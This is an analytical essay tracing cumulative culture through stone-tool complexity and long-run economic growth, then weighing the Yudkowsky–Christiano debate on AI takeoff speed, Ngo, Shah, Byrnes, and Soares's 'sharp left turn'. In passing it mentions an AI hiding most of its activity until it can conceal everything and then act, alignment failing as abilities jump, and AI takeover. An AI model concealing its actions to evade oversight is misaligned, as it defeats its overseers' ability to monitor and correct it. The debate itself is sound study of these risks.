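Beads and pigments are too rare to show when culture started to accumulate, but stone tools survive from every period. Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began*, used stone tools to measure how much toolmakers had to know. They checked published descriptions of each manufacturing sequence against a list of 33 techniques, such as turning the stone between blows, striking with a soft hammer or pressing flakes off instead of knocking them off. A sequence scores one point for each technique it includes, however often the toolmaker repeated it.

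They then used three kinds of evidence to estimate what toolmakers can achieve without cumulative culture. The first was tool use by chimpanzees. *The Evolution of Stone Tool Traditions* (Paige 2022) describes chimpanzees in the Republic of Congo that use six steps to prepare plant stems for catching termites, including stripping, shortening and splitting the stem, fraying its end and later tidying the bristles. Cracking nuts with a hammer and anvil counts as two steps. The second was an experiment by Mark Moore and Yinika Perston, who repeatedly struck flakes from a stone at randomly chosen places. Although they had no plan for the result, they produced objects resembling handaxes and sequences of up to five steps. The third came from people with no experience of making stone tools.

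The baseline is therefore one to six steps. According to ASU News' *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024), tools stayed within this range from 3.3 million to about 1.8 million years ago. Over the next 1.2 million years, they took four to seven steps to make, at most one more than the baseline's maximum. After about 600,000 years ago, they took five to 18. Paige and Perreault conclude that human ancestors were relying on cumulative culture by then.

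The date for the start of cumulative culture depends on how far tool complexity must exceed the baseline. In his earlier thesis, Paige used much the same count and concluded that cumulative culture was probably developing by about two million years ago, partly because a site in Uganda, about 1.8 million years old, had a seven-step sequence, one step more than the chimpanzees' six. The 2024 paper uses a stricter criterion, that tools be significantly more complex than the baseline, which makes the date more than a million years later. The early evidence is also limited, since the thesis has only 12 sequences from before 800,000 years ago.

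Paige also tested whether the rate at which toolmakers reached new levels of complexity had changed. Assuming exactly one change, he found that it probably came between 740,000 and 40,000 years ago. When he counted kinds of tool instead of steps, the range covered the entire record, so he could not rule out a steady rate throughout.

Stone tools are also only part of what people made. In Scientific American's *Humans Started Passing Down Knowledge to Future Generations 600,000 Years Ago*, the anthropologist Alex Mesoudi suggests that ropes, nets and wooden structures may have started accumulating earlier and left no trace. At Kalambo Falls in Zambia, waterlogged ground happened to preserve two logs that someone had notched to fit together about 476,000 years ago. In *A Dataset Describing the Manufacturing of Stone Tools Over 3 Million Years*, Paige and Perreault (2023) acknowledge that their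 data include nothing from South America, West Africa, or Asia beyond its western edge.

Research from 2025 mostly supports a long slow start. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examined the dates of African sites with the simplest flaked tools and found no gap long enough to suggest that people had lost the ability to make them. People may have passed on the knowledge for over a million years while adding little to it. But the tools are easy enough to reinvent that a continuous record doesn't prove the knowledge was passed on without a break. At Jaljulia in Israel, some toolmakers prepared handaxes so that a flake struck from them would have a chosen shape. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* treats this as evidence of cumulative culture by the end of the Lower Palaeolithic (the first of the Old Stone Age's three divisions),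 which fits Paige and Perreault's date.

If the date of 600,000 years ago is right, the change came before *Homo sapiens* and perhaps before the ancestors of Neanderthals and modern humans separated. In Paige's thesis, the typical Neanderthal toolmaking sequence has 10.5 steps, and the typical *Homo sapiens* sequence before farming has 10. After farming began, the figure is only 11.5. By then people were improving crops, buildings and eventually metals, so the number of steps in making a stone tool was no longer a useful measure of what they knew.

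### Growth after farming

Economists can follow later growth through estimates of world output. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, combined them with estimates of prehistoric population, on the assumption that most people before industry lived near subsistence, so that output rose roughly in line with population. He concluded that growth had come in separate modes, each with a constant doubling time over a hundred times shorter than the last. In the revision of May 2000 his preferred model gives these figures:

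| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Doublings of output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BCE | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | more than 9.2 |

He also lists an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains, which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

The model combines an old economy *x* with a new one *y* by the formula (*x*ᵃ + *y*ᵃ)^(1/*a*). If *a* is 1, their outputs add up. A larger *a* makes the switch to the bigger economy sharper, and an *a* near zero makes it very gradual. The best-fitting *a* was 2.4 for the transition to farming and 0.094 for the transition to industry. Hanson attributes the difference to farmers competing with hunters for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other. The slow transition to industry also explains the strange date of 2020,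 because in this model industry was still taking over when he wrote. World output now takes about 25 years to double, so the speed-up to a doubling time of 6.3 years has not happened.

Hanson suggested that another transition of the same kind would bring the doubling time to about two weeks. This is the background to his remark in Hanson and Yudkowsky that at most three bursts of tools improving one another have ever substantially changed world growth rates.

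The main alternative is a single accelerating curve. The economist Michael Kremer proposed in 1993 that more people have more ideas, which let the land support still more people. If the growth rate rises in proportion to the size of the economy, each doubling takes half as long as the last, and the curve reaches infinity on a definite date. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and found that it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. Population growth has slowed a lot since then.

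*Hyperbolic growth* lists how long successive doublings of output have taken since the year 0. The first took about 1,000 years and the next ones about 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. The 200-year doubling ended in 1765, before industry had spread far, which is hard to reconcile with a farming mode that has a constant 900-year doubling time. But the doublings since 1975 have taken 20 years or more, which doesn't fit the single hyperbolic curve. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* links the slowdown to the fall in population growth as countries become rich.

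Hanson's model fits his data better than a single curve does, with an average error of 1.7% compared with 10%. But it has eight adjustable parameters, while a simple hyperbola has two or three. His data before 10,000 BCE also consist of only two population estimates, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BCE, so his hunting mode is little more than a line through those two points and the start of farming.

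The figures for early farmers are not much better. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* finds that estimates of ancient population are too unreliable to support the single-curve theory. One commenter on the paper, who had built a statistical model of long-run growth, doubts that elaborate mathematics can get more out of such data than informal debate can. Growth has clearly sped up enormously since people began to farm, but the data can't show whether it did so in two jumps or continuously.

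### Years, generations and person-years

Whether a change counts as rapid depends on the unit of time. The table divides the past two million years in three ways, assuming 25 years per generation. A person-year is one person living for one year. Person-year totals before farming are based on Hanson's two population estimates and a figure of four million people 12,000 years ago, assuming steady growth in between. Totals after farming began are based on standard estimates of world population.

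| Period | Years | Generations | Person-years | Share of years | Share of person-years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million to 600,000 years ago | 1,400,000 | 56,000 | 250 billion | 70% | 9% |
| 600,000 to 50,000 years ago | 550,000 | 22,000 | 1,010 billion | 27% | 36% |
| 50,000 to 12,000 years ago | 38,000 | 1,520 | 140 billion | 2% | 5% |
| 12,000 to 250 years ago | 11,750 | 470 | 740 billion | 0.6% | 27% |
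| Last 250 years | 250 | 10 | 640 billion | 0.01% | 23% |

The industrial era makes up about 1/8,000 of this history in years, but almost a quarter in person-years, because the population has been so much larger.

Much of the acceleration disappears when growth is measured per person-year lived instead of per year. World output doubled about every 230,000 years before farming, every 1,500 years between farming and industry, and every 35 years since. Each doubling took about 160 billion person-years in the first period, 100 billion in the second and 90 billion in the third. From the first period to the third, the growth rate rose more than six-thousandfold when measured per year, but less than twofold per person-year. Kremer's theory predicts roughly this. In it, a population of *N* people grows at a rate of *aN* per year, or *a* per person-year, so a doubling takes about 0.69/*a* person-years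 at any population size.

The match may be a coincidence, because the prehistoric figures are very uncertain. If there were on average only a fifth as many foragers as Hanson's estimates imply, each doubling of output took them about 30 billion person-years, and people would since have become less productive by this measure. Output is also an imperfect measure of knowledge, since foragers could increase their numbers just by moving into empty land.

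Each unit suits a different question. Natural selection works over generations, and a gene with a 3% advantage could have spread in the 1,520 generations between 50,000 and 12,000 years ago, but not in the ten since the Industrial Revolution began. Person-years matter more for invention, since they measure how many people had a chance to discover something. Years matter for a society that has to respond to a change.

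### The phase change that fits best

The idea that a late mutation suddenly made people modern has the least support, because people were making beads and using pigments long before the proposed date. A slow phase change is more plausible. In this account, culture began to accumulate around 600,000 years ago in more than one human species, and for several hundred thousand years innovations kept appearing and dying out locally.

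Hanson's doubling times imply that output grew by a factor of only about 1.00008 per generation under hunting and about 1.02 under farming. If population is a fair guide to culture, then for most of this time culture's multiplication factor k was closer to 1 than the 1.0006 of Fermi's reactor. The two fastest accelerations, farming and industry, came much later and did not require a new kind of brain.

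The first part of this account rests mainly on one measure of stone tools and a small early sample. We also don't know how accurately people copied one another 600,000 years ago or how many of them were in contact, so the claim that a small change in either one started the growth is still a guess.

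## The inference from evolution to AI, and what evolution was selecting for

It takes several steps to get from the history of one ape lineage to a prediction about AI, and people who make the argument often skip some of them. In full, it goes roughly like this:

1. A small change in brains gave humans vastly more power than chimpanzees have.
2. Similar changes are possible in AI, and developers will make them within months or years.
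3. An AI system just below the threshold will be of little use, so nothing that comes before the threshold will prepare the world for what comes after it.
4. Therefore, a hard takeoff is likely.

The claim about brains is mostly sound if "small" means anatomically small, though culture accounts for much of the effect. Most of the dispute is about whether AI developers are in a position like evolution's, and whether AI below the threshold would be of little use.

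### The argument as Yudkowsky and Soares now put it

On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares say that AI will "probably" cross a critical threshold. They accept that AI progress looks smooth by some measures, but reply that human evolution was smooth too. Brains got bigger and better in small steps, and eventually people walked on the Moon. Similarly, a fission chain reaction starts to grow when the multiplication factor k passes 1, although the underlying physics stays the same. A smooth trend in one quantity therefore doesn't guarantee smooth effects.

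They also point out how quickly AI systems grow. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had about 1.5 billion weights. An unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released about four years later, is 1.8 trillion, or 1,200 times as many. At that average pace, models tripled or quadrupled in size every seven to nine months, and a human brain is only three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's. But a weight is not equivalent to a neuron, and growth of 1,200 times includes five or six such increases, none of which set off a hard takeoff.

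Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to know which increase in ability would make AI improve abruptly. The decisive change in humans may have been the ability to communicate, the ability to grasp abstract concepts, something nobody has thought of, or a mixture of abilities that each had to be good enough before the combination worked. AI systems have had some knowledge of language and science from the beginning, so these may not act as thresholds for them. An AI might instead lack long-term memory or the ability to keep learning, and improve abruptly once it has them. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a model three or four times larger might be enough, or that it might take a new design and a decade of research.

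This honesty makes the argument hard to test. If a larger model turns out to be only slightly better, the threshold may be further on. The argument is more useful as a reason to prepare early than as a forecast, and Yudkowsky and Soares largely use it that way. They say their main case, that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone, doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. It requires only that AI systems keep getting better at predicting and steering events until they surpass people, however long that takes.

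### Christiano's objection

In "Takeoff speeds", Christiano argues that technological ability jumped suddenly in human evolution because evolution wasn't selecting for it. Natural selection rewards chimpanzees for surviving and reproducing as chimpanzees, which overlaps only a little with designing tools, doing science and accumulating culture, so it would be unsurprising if a few simple changes made them far better at all three. On his account, the traits that an optimising process rewards change smoothly, while other traits can change very quickly.

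Christiano gives two reasons why evolution selected little for technological skill, even though technology turned out to be enormously good for human reproduction. Natural selection can't favor a skill because it will matter to an animal's distant descendants. It also acts mainly on individuals, who barely benefit from passing knowledge on, even if the group benefits a lot. Boyd and Richerson's model of social learning provides an example. Learning by observation brings a large benefit only once it is common, so selection could fail to favor it for millions of years.

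The traits that selection favours can also change quickly. Once a species depends on tools and teaching, selection starts to favour brains that are better at both. Christiano doesn't expect an equivalent shift in AI, because developers want useful systems from the start. If generality is very helpful, they will sacrifice speed or spend more money to get it early. The first general AI systems would then be much weaker than people, and would become more useful fairly steadily. Chimpanzees are nearly useless as engineers, but an AI at a comparable stage wouldn't be, because its developers would have designed it to be useful.

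If Christiano is right, then before AI reaches the human level, society will have weaker general systems to learn from and developers will have used up many of the easy improvements. His objection is compatible with fast AI progress and with AI eventually surpassing people by a wide margin.

### Four years before one year

Christiano counts a takeoff as slow if world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, and a one-year doubling means growth of 100%.

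The test allows for very fast change. If each doubling takes half as long as the last, a four-year doubling is followed by a two-year doubling and then a one-year doubling. This counts as a slow takeoff, even though only two years separate the end of the four-year doubling from the start of the one-year doubling.

The name "slow takeoff" has caused confusion. The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* says readers will take "slow" to mean that powerful AI is a long way off, and suggests "smooth" and "sharp" instead. Christiano says a slow takeoff means that AI affects the world sooner, because weaker systems have large effects before superintelligence arrives. Yudkowsky answers that these effects come sooner only relative to superintelligence. Someone who expects a slow takeoff may also expect superintelligence later, so the large effects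 could still be further from the present.

In the 2021 debate, Christiano gave about a 30% chance to a one-year doubling with no four-year doubling before it. He chose this pattern because it would break with any plausible historical precedent. He gave a 10 to 20% chance to the more extreme kind of future Yudkowsky imagines.

World output is a questionable measure of takeoff, though. Yudkowsky expects it to stay on trend until AI suddenly kills everyone, partly because regulation and slow adoption will keep weaker AI from affecting the economy much. For example, he says, people can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that does it in an hour saves almost no time, because approval takes far longer. If he is right about regulation, a takeoff could fail Christiano's test even if AI capabilities had improved smoothly. Christiano himself thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse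 or are unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then suddenly start.

### Whether developers could overlook something simple

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo examines two assumptions that Christiano's argument seems to rely on. The first, to which Ngo gives a probability of 50%, is that simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture if evolution had selected for that ability. The second, to which he gives 30%, is that AI developers will keep pursuing every simple change that would make their systems much more powerful.

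Ngo thinks chimpanzees have fairly good memories and social skills, and mainly lack cultural skills such as language, imitation and teaching. His leading explanation, which he gives a 45% probability, is that selection never directly favoured these skills. Language is useless to a speaker unless others listen, and listeners have to worry about being lied to. This explanation fits Christiano's view, but Ngo has a doubt about it because many animals have overcome similar problems of trust, perhaps by cooperating with relatives first, and he would expect simple forms of culture to have spread the same way.

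Another explanation, given a 40% probability, is that advanced cultural skills aren't very useful until an animal has nearly human abilities in other respects. If animals copy a skill correctly 90% of the time, a chain of copying lasts about ten steps on average. At 95%, it lasts about twenty. A modest improvement in memory or attention could therefore make culture much more useful. The last explanation, given the remaining 15%, is that cultural skills are too complex for an animal to acquire without other advanced abilities. In both cases, progress is abrupt because the skills depend on one another, so it could also be abrupt in a process that aimed at culture all along.

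If Christiano's argument needs both of Ngo's conditions, and they are independent, it has only a 15% chance of holding. One reader of the post calculated this and asked why Ngo had moved only slightly towards a very fast takeoff. Ngo replied that after so many layers of argument he had little confidence that they were still arguing about the right thing. His caution seems justified, because the condition about chimpanzees is ambiguous. Humans evolved from apes not very different from chimpanzees, so in one sense there must have been a fairly simple route to human intelligence. Ngo explained that he meant changes that about 100,000 years of moderate selection for simple culture could produce.

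The condition about developers is easier to assess from history. Ngo notes that AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. He also doubts that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could help an ape. Developers might similarly overlook some simple idea for years.

Growing computing power could make such an oversight more serious. If more computing can replace good ideas, steady growth in computing will smooth out progress. But if good ideas produce larger gains when more computing is available, an idea that arrives ten years late may cause a much larger jump than it would have at first. Ngo's best guess was that AI had moved towards the second situation, though he was very unsure. An overhang could therefore build up even though everyone involved wants useful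 systems.

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that Ngo had changed the subject from what evolution selects for to how well it selects. Suppose a physics student learns the mathematics that physics requires, then later needs abstract algebra for a problem in general relativity and picks it up quickly. The student's ability in abstract algebra would jump suddenly, but only because the student had been trying to learn something else. Shah says human technological ability jumped for the same reason. Even if developers were as bad at optimising as evolution, he would expect continuous progress as long as they judged AI systems by their usefulness.

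Ngo and Shah also disagree about what would happen if someone bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation, choosing in each generation the animals that seemed furthest along. Shah thinks the monkeys would improve much more steadily than human ancestors did, at least if the breeder also rewarded early signs of intelligence and culture. Ngo leans slightly towards thinking they wouldn't. No one has run such an experiment, and the result would depend on the same unknown facts about how mental skills fit together.

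Shah is right that a change in what is being selected for can produce a jump by itself. But AI developers select for usefulness less directly than he suggests. They keep the methods that produce useful systems, while the training process, which does most of the detailed design, rewards a language model for predicting text and then for whatever the developers can measure. Ngo calls the possible result "capabilities misspecification", meaning that training produces abilities that aren't quite the ones developers wanted. A skill that nobody knows how to reward could remain weak for years, then improve quickly once somebody finds a way to train it.

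Such a jump might still have a modest effect because, as Ngo mentions in a footnote, people can supply the abilities that an AI lacks, so it can be valuable without being able to do a whole job. A wild animal has to do everything for itself, whereas a sheepdog is useful to a farmer even though it could never run a farm. This is a problem for the claim that AI below the threshold will be of little use, since no one existed during human evolution who could have put *Homo erectus* to work.

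### The 2021 exchange

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated "Takeoff speeds", Yudkowsky made concessions on the point about selection. He said that neither humans nor chimpanzees evolved to be general, so the path to generality should look at least somewhat different when developers are trying to reach it. He considered it "very plausibly true" that the first AI with general intelligence would be less capable than a human. He also agreed that GPT-3, then a leading language model, was more general in a shallow way than an animal at a similar stage.

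He denied that any of this implies a slow takeoff. The human case shows that natural selection could add a few genes to something like a chimpanzee and produce an animal that could master many new domains at once. Developers might take another route, but such a design would still be possible, and someone might find it before weaker systems had time to double the world economy. A general AI that started out weaker than a human might not stay weaker for long if its developers gave it a hundred times more computing power.

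Yudkowsky thought Christiano's main mistake was assuming that a system with nearly all of the technology would have nearly all of the effect. By his reckoning, chimpanzees have at least 95% of the relevant brain technology, but they have got nowhere near 10% of the way to the Moon. He knew of no cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had 95% of its ideas and did 10% as many transactions. He also argued that the environment can turn a small difference in ability into a large difference in behaviour. For example, an AI that could hide 95% of what it was doing would have reason to wait until it could hide everything, and might then act.

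Christiano agreed that AI could eventually improve itself very quickly, but argued that it would overtake human researchers roughly when it could double its abilities in a year, long before it could double them in ten seconds. He made the same argument about evolution, saying that culture became the main source of change in human abilities when it was about as fast as genetic evolution, rather than only once it was enormously faster.

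In his picture, AI first doubles the speed of AI research as a whole. That speed might double again six months later, and again three months after that. If one system could improve itself from modest to overwhelming abilities in a day, an earlier system could have done it in a month, and that system would have got there first. Yudkowsky answered that a feedback loop doesn't need a long intermediate stage. A reactor with a k of 0.999 behaves very differently from one with a k of 1.001, though their designs are similar. But growth can be slow at first when k is only slightly above 1, as it was when Fermi's reactor started up. Yudkowsky's reply works only if k keeps rising quickly after it passes 1, or if each step takes very little time.

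They also disagreed about whether a dangerous system could come from a neglected part of the field. Christiano attributed sudden progress in the board game Go to a large laboratory taking over a problem that much smaller teams had been working on. He thought a similar jump would be much harder in an industry that had already invested trillions of dollars in closely related technology. Yudkowsky said that important inventions often come from areas where few people are investing. He gave the example of the Wright brothers, who built an aeroplane that flew when others didn't, despite all the money being spent on transport in general. Even in a crowded field, he argued, somebody might put a billion dollars into the decisive method before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it.

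Christiano wanted Yudkowsky to make testable predictions, and offered one himself about Codex, an OpenAI system that writes computer code. He guessed that it would initially earn less than $10 million a year and that its income might then double annually. Yudkowsky said he wouldn't be very surprised if the technology stagnated for five years, or if it made a massive leap within two and programmers everywhere adopted it. He thought the decisive system would be the first to find the real core of general intelligence, or to push k above 1, and that this might happen shortly before the end of the world. Christiano called these models "bonkers" and said he would love to bet on them, but the two could not agree on a bet that Yudkowsky could win in time to collect.

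This is a weakness in Yudkowsky's position, though it doesn't make the position false. Steady progress before the threshold is compatible with his view, so it can count only slightly against it. Christiano's view predicts steady progress, so it deserves more credit if that progress occurs. Yudkowsky did agree that AI causing 10% growth in world output in a single year would look much more like the future Christiano expected.

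### A new kind of AI

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, revives the claim that AI will be of little use until shortly before it becomes overwhelming. He exempts today's language models, which are already useful but he doesn't expect to lead to superintelligence. He expects a different kind of AI, one that works more like the brain, to go from "seemingly irrelevant" to superhuman after perhaps zero to 30 person-years of further research. He says that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario about rapid progress in language models, implies millions of person-years for the same advance.

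Byrnes describes the human cortex as more or less one learning method repeated across about 100 million similar units. People with the same kind of brain invented farming, science and rockets without any redesign, and they can learn to control a new kind of robot remotely with a few hours of practice. From this, he infers that intelligence has a fairly simple core that researchers haven't discovered yet. He guesses that an AI with this core could learn everything it needed on something like a single gaming graphics chip.

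The takeoff Byrnes describes doesn't require recursive self-improvement. The new method would be so good at learning that a few researchers could finish developing it before anyone put an early version to use. He thinks the method will probably arrive in 5 to 25 years, though he treats these numbers as little more than a guess. He concedes that very profitable technologies seldom make sudden leaps that could have happened years earlier, but offers Bitcoin, wheeled suitcases and perhaps nuclear chain reactions as exceptions.

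Critics who replied to the post accepted that a better method might exist, but doubted that it would go unnoticed until it was nearly finished. One argued that researchers would first have an inefficient version. Someone with a large data centre would then use that version to automate much of AI research, more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming chip. Developers might also make the method useful sooner by combining it with language models or training it on human examples. The critic also pointed out that a simple idea can take a long time to work well. The core of a modern language model would fit in a 30-page guide, but developing it into current systems took years of research.

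Human skill at Go varies widely, and AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the game, gained roughly two to four standard deviations of human skill for each tenfold increase in computing. From these figures, the critic estimated that going from a skilled amateur to well beyond the best human would take about 30 to 300 times more computing. For AI in general, the critic expected a gain of only about 1.2 standard deviations per tenfold increase around the level of top human experts. Covering the same distance, about 5.5 standard deviations, would then take between four and five tenfold increases, or 10,000 to 100,000 times more computing, though better methods could provide some of the improvement without more computing.

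Another commenter used evolution to argue against Byrnes. Natural selection keeps a change only if it helps immediately, or at least does no harm, so the human brain probably consists of many innovations that were each useful by themselves. If there were twenty, researchers who had found ten should already have something valuable. A third participant answered that engineers needn't develop the innovations in the order evolution did. If someone copies a modern steam engine part by part, it may do nothing until the last part is in place, even though cruder engines worked well for decades.

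Byrnes replied that his estimate begins only when the new AI does something impressive that existing systems can't do. Most of the work could come before that. This makes the claim easier to defend, but it also gives less reason to expect that the world will be unprepared. The more capable language models become, the later a rival method will stand out, and the shorter the remaining distance to superintelligence will look. But by then language models will have changed the world considerably. The claim therefore depends less on the chimpanzee comparison than on his belief that language models will stop well short of human abilities, which he doesn't argue for in the post.

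### How much one case can show

Humans are a single example, which is enough to prove that minds capable of building a technological civilisation are possible and that natural selection could produce them from an ape without many genetic changes. One example is much weaker evidence about how often a search for intelligence produces a sudden jump, because nobody has watched evolution run repeatedly under different conditions.

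Christiano uses probability to limit how strongly the human jump can support a sharp threshold. Suppose there is no such threshold, so intelligence would improve smoothly under a process that aimed at it. Let *q* be the probability that evolution would still neglect technological ability and then stumble on it, as he describes. The probability of the human jump is then at least *q* without a sharp threshold and at most 1 with one. Observing the jump can therefore multiply the odds in favour of a sharp threshold by at most 1/*q*.

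Someone who initially gives a sharp threshold a 10% probability has odds of 1 to 9. If *q* is 50%, the human case can at most double these odds, raising the probability to 18%. The limit is 36% if *q* is 20%, and 69% if *q* is 5%. The starting figure of 10% is arbitrary, but the calculation shows that any disagreement about how far the human case can raise it has to be about *q*.

Yudkowsky thinks *q* is low, because theories invented to explain away an awkward fact usually turn out to be wrong. That suspicion is reasonable in general, but Boyd and Richerson described their valley in 1996 to explain why cumulative culture is rare among animals, long before Christiano used it in an argument about AI. In the simulations by Muthukrishna and colleagues, too, most species never acquired cumulative culture. These models rest on assumptions their makers chose, so they can't give *q* a value, but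 they make it hard to believe that *q* is tiny.

Ngo looked for other leaps that evolution might have missed for a long time, and suggested the origin of multicellular life and the Cambrian explosion. He also considered invasive species and runaway sexual selection, in which a preference for some feature and the feature itself drive each other to extremes. He thought these last two were better examples of a change in what selection rewards. They fit Christiano's account of humans rather well. Outside biology, both sides can find technologies that support their view. Fission and the first aeroplane were sharp jumps, but they are memorable partly because they were unusual, and Ngo expects Christiano to cite evidence from AI Impacts that such jumps are uncommon.

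### What each side compares

Evolution and AI development can resemble each other in how they search for better minds, in the minds they produce, or in how those minds affect the world. Much of the disagreement arises because people switch between these comparisons without saying so.

| Level of the analogy | Human case | Counterpart in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Selection process | Natural selection for reproductive success | Training, and developers' choices between systems |
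| Resulting mind | The human brain | A trained AI system |
| Effects on the world | Humans dominate other species | AI transforms the economy or takes control |

Christiano and Shah argue mainly about the selection process. Their claim that natural selection and AI developers reward different things is well supported, and the essay *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* also treats this difference as central to the objection. The objection shows that the jump from chimpanzees to humans could have happened without a sharp threshold in intelligence. It doesn't rule out such a threshold, because developers who aim at general intelligence may still need several abilities before any of them is very useful.

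Yudkowsky and Byrnes argue mainly from the mind that evolution produced. If a design can learn almost anything, it doesn't matter why evolution came across it. This is a good reply to anyone who says evolution's aims make the human case irrelevant, but it is little help in predicting how soon developers will find a similar design, or how useful their systems will be by then. They also attribute to the brain an ability that people partly owe to culture. Pope, in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that culture let humans pass on what they had learned in their lifetimes, a change that AI developers may not be able to repeat.

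The claim that weaker AI will leave the world unprepared is about AI's effects, where human evolution and AI development differ most. People can watch AI systems improve, use the weaker ones and learn from their failures, whereas no other species could watch human ancestors make better tools and decide how to respond. Yudkowsky doubts that people will use this chance well. He cites COVID-19, which came in fairly predictable waves, and complains that regulators still moved at a leisurely pace and that nobody was rushing to build more vaccine factories. This is a judgement about institutions, so comparisons between human and chimpanzee brains are not evidence for or against it.

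## Whether culture was a one-time gain that AI already has

A species can start accumulating culture only once. If doing so gave humans most of their lead over other apes, and if AI systems are already past the equivalent stage, human evolution gives little reason to expect a similar jump in AI. The AI researcher Quintin Pope argued this in 2023, in reply to a 2022 prediction by Nate Soares.

### The sharp left turn

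In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares expects that some team will eventually build an AI whose abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training. He calls this the "sharp left turn". He thinks the AI could master physics, bioengineering and psychology well enough to threaten the whole world, without having practised its most impressive feats. He points out that humans reached the Moon without generations of natural selection against bad rocket engineers. An AI might make this leap by redesigning itself, but he doesn't think it has to, because people overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

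Soares also expects alignment, which is how well an AI's goals match the ones its developers intended, to fail just as the AI's abilities take off. He again argues from human history. Natural selection favored human ancestors who had more descendants, and they evolved hunger and sexual desire, which served that end well enough at the time. When people became clever enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their goal, and they invented condoms so they could have sex without having children.

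Pope denies that this resembles an AI going from training into use, because people today learn from birth in the modern world. He says an ancient childhood and a modern one are more like two separate training runs. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review of the debate, agrees that evolution is a poor model of AI training. It instead imagines a designer called Ev, who gives humans their drives 100,000 years ago, tests them in Africa and comes back today. Ice cream, video games and contraceptive pills would surprise her, even though she designed every drive. Developers who let an AI invent new things might get similar surprises. They can watch their AI much more closely than Ev watched humans, but the review expresses doubt that this will be enough.

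Before Pope wrote, Soares had heard the objection that other groups would have slightly weaker AI systems and could keep the first powerful one in check. He answered that the one known case of evolving intelligence produced "sharply kinked" curves. With their machines, humans far exceed other animals in flying speed, altitude and the weight they can carry. But *Homo sapiens* had existed for about 300,000 years before building an aeroplane, so these kinks don't date from any change in the brain. Soares mentions the possibility that culture gave humans their power and that nothing within an existing culture could repeat the gain, but he chooses not to argue about it.

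### Pope's explanation of the human jump

An animal's brain changes as it learns, and the members of one generation go through many billions of learning steps over their lives. Nearly all of that learning disappears when they die, and the next generation starts again with slightly different genes. According to Pope, brains had long been far better than natural selection at acquiring abilities, but the gains didn't add up from one generation to the next. Culture changed this by letting people pass on part of what they had learned.

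Pope estimates how much difference this made by assuming that a brain takes two learning steps per second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

2 steps per second × 31.6 million seconds per year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion steps

If culture preserves only one part in 10,000 of what people learn, about 126,000 steps' worth of learning survives each generation. Natural selection takes one step in the same time, so culture is roughly 100,000 times faster.

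The inputs are guesses, but the conclusion doesn't depend much on them, since culture would lose its lead only if people passed on less than about a billionth of what they learn. The conclusion does assume that one learning step equals one generation of natural selection. Pope considers this cautious because brains probably learn more per step. But much of what a person learns is also learned by everyone else, such as how to walk or recognise a face, so passing it on would add nothing. His figure compares numbers of steps, and the lead in useful knowledge could be much smaller. The figure also can't apply to the early Stone Age, when tools hardly changed.

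AI developers put most of their computing into one large training run and keep the result. To copy evolution, they would have to start millions of small AI systems from scratch, let each one learn for billions of steps, delete them all, adjust the design slightly and begin again. If the systems then found a way to pass on what they had learned, their abilities would rise sharply. Researchers have experimented with training on two levels, but one well-known method used only 10 to 40 times as much computing on the inner level as on the outer one. A later team got about the same performance after removing almost all the inner learning. Pope therefore thinks AI training has no billionfold waste to eliminate.

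Each new leading model mostly starts from scratch, so some earlier learning is wasted. Pope answers that each model uses several times as much computing as the one before. If the factor is ten, all the earlier models together used 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 1/9 as much computing as the newest, so reusing that work perfectly would add only about 11%. With a factor of three it would add 50%, which is useful but far smaller than the gain he attributes to culture.

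Pope still thinks a fast takeoff is possible. AI systems might speed up AI research or seek out new training data, for example by running biology experiments much faster than people can. He expects either process to be less abrupt than the human jump and thinks people should judge both from evidence about AI.

### What animals already passed on

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thinks Pope has the evolutionary history wrong. Animals pass on a great deal without genes. Young animals learn by watching their parents, mothers influence their offspring through hormones and conditions in the womb, and beavers leave their dams to the next generation. Passing on what one has learned is so useful that ways of doing it have evolved many times. Kulveit therefore finds it suspicious that such an enormous gain from it would still have been available to humans.

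Kulveit also cites mirror neurons, which fire both when a monkey performs an action and when it sees another monkey do the same. Mirror neurons make up about 10% of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex, and he infers that monkeys have plenty of capacity to imitate. This is weak evidence, because a neuron can respond to an action without helping the animal copy it. Boyd and Richerson reported that capuchin monkeys don't learn by observation at all.

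Pope replies that the animals' channels are saturated. A young beaver may inherit a dam, but beavers today inherit no more than beavers did a thousand generations ago, whereas human culture gives each generation a bigger head start than the last. In terms of cultural accumulation, the multiplication factor k is below 1 for these animals and has risen above 1 for humans. This fits research on chimpanzees and bumblebees, which can learn a trick from others but haven't been seen to build on it. Kulveit answers that animals could probably transmit more than they do, so capacity isn't what holds them back. Perhaps the benefits of transmitting more didn't outweigh the drawbacks.

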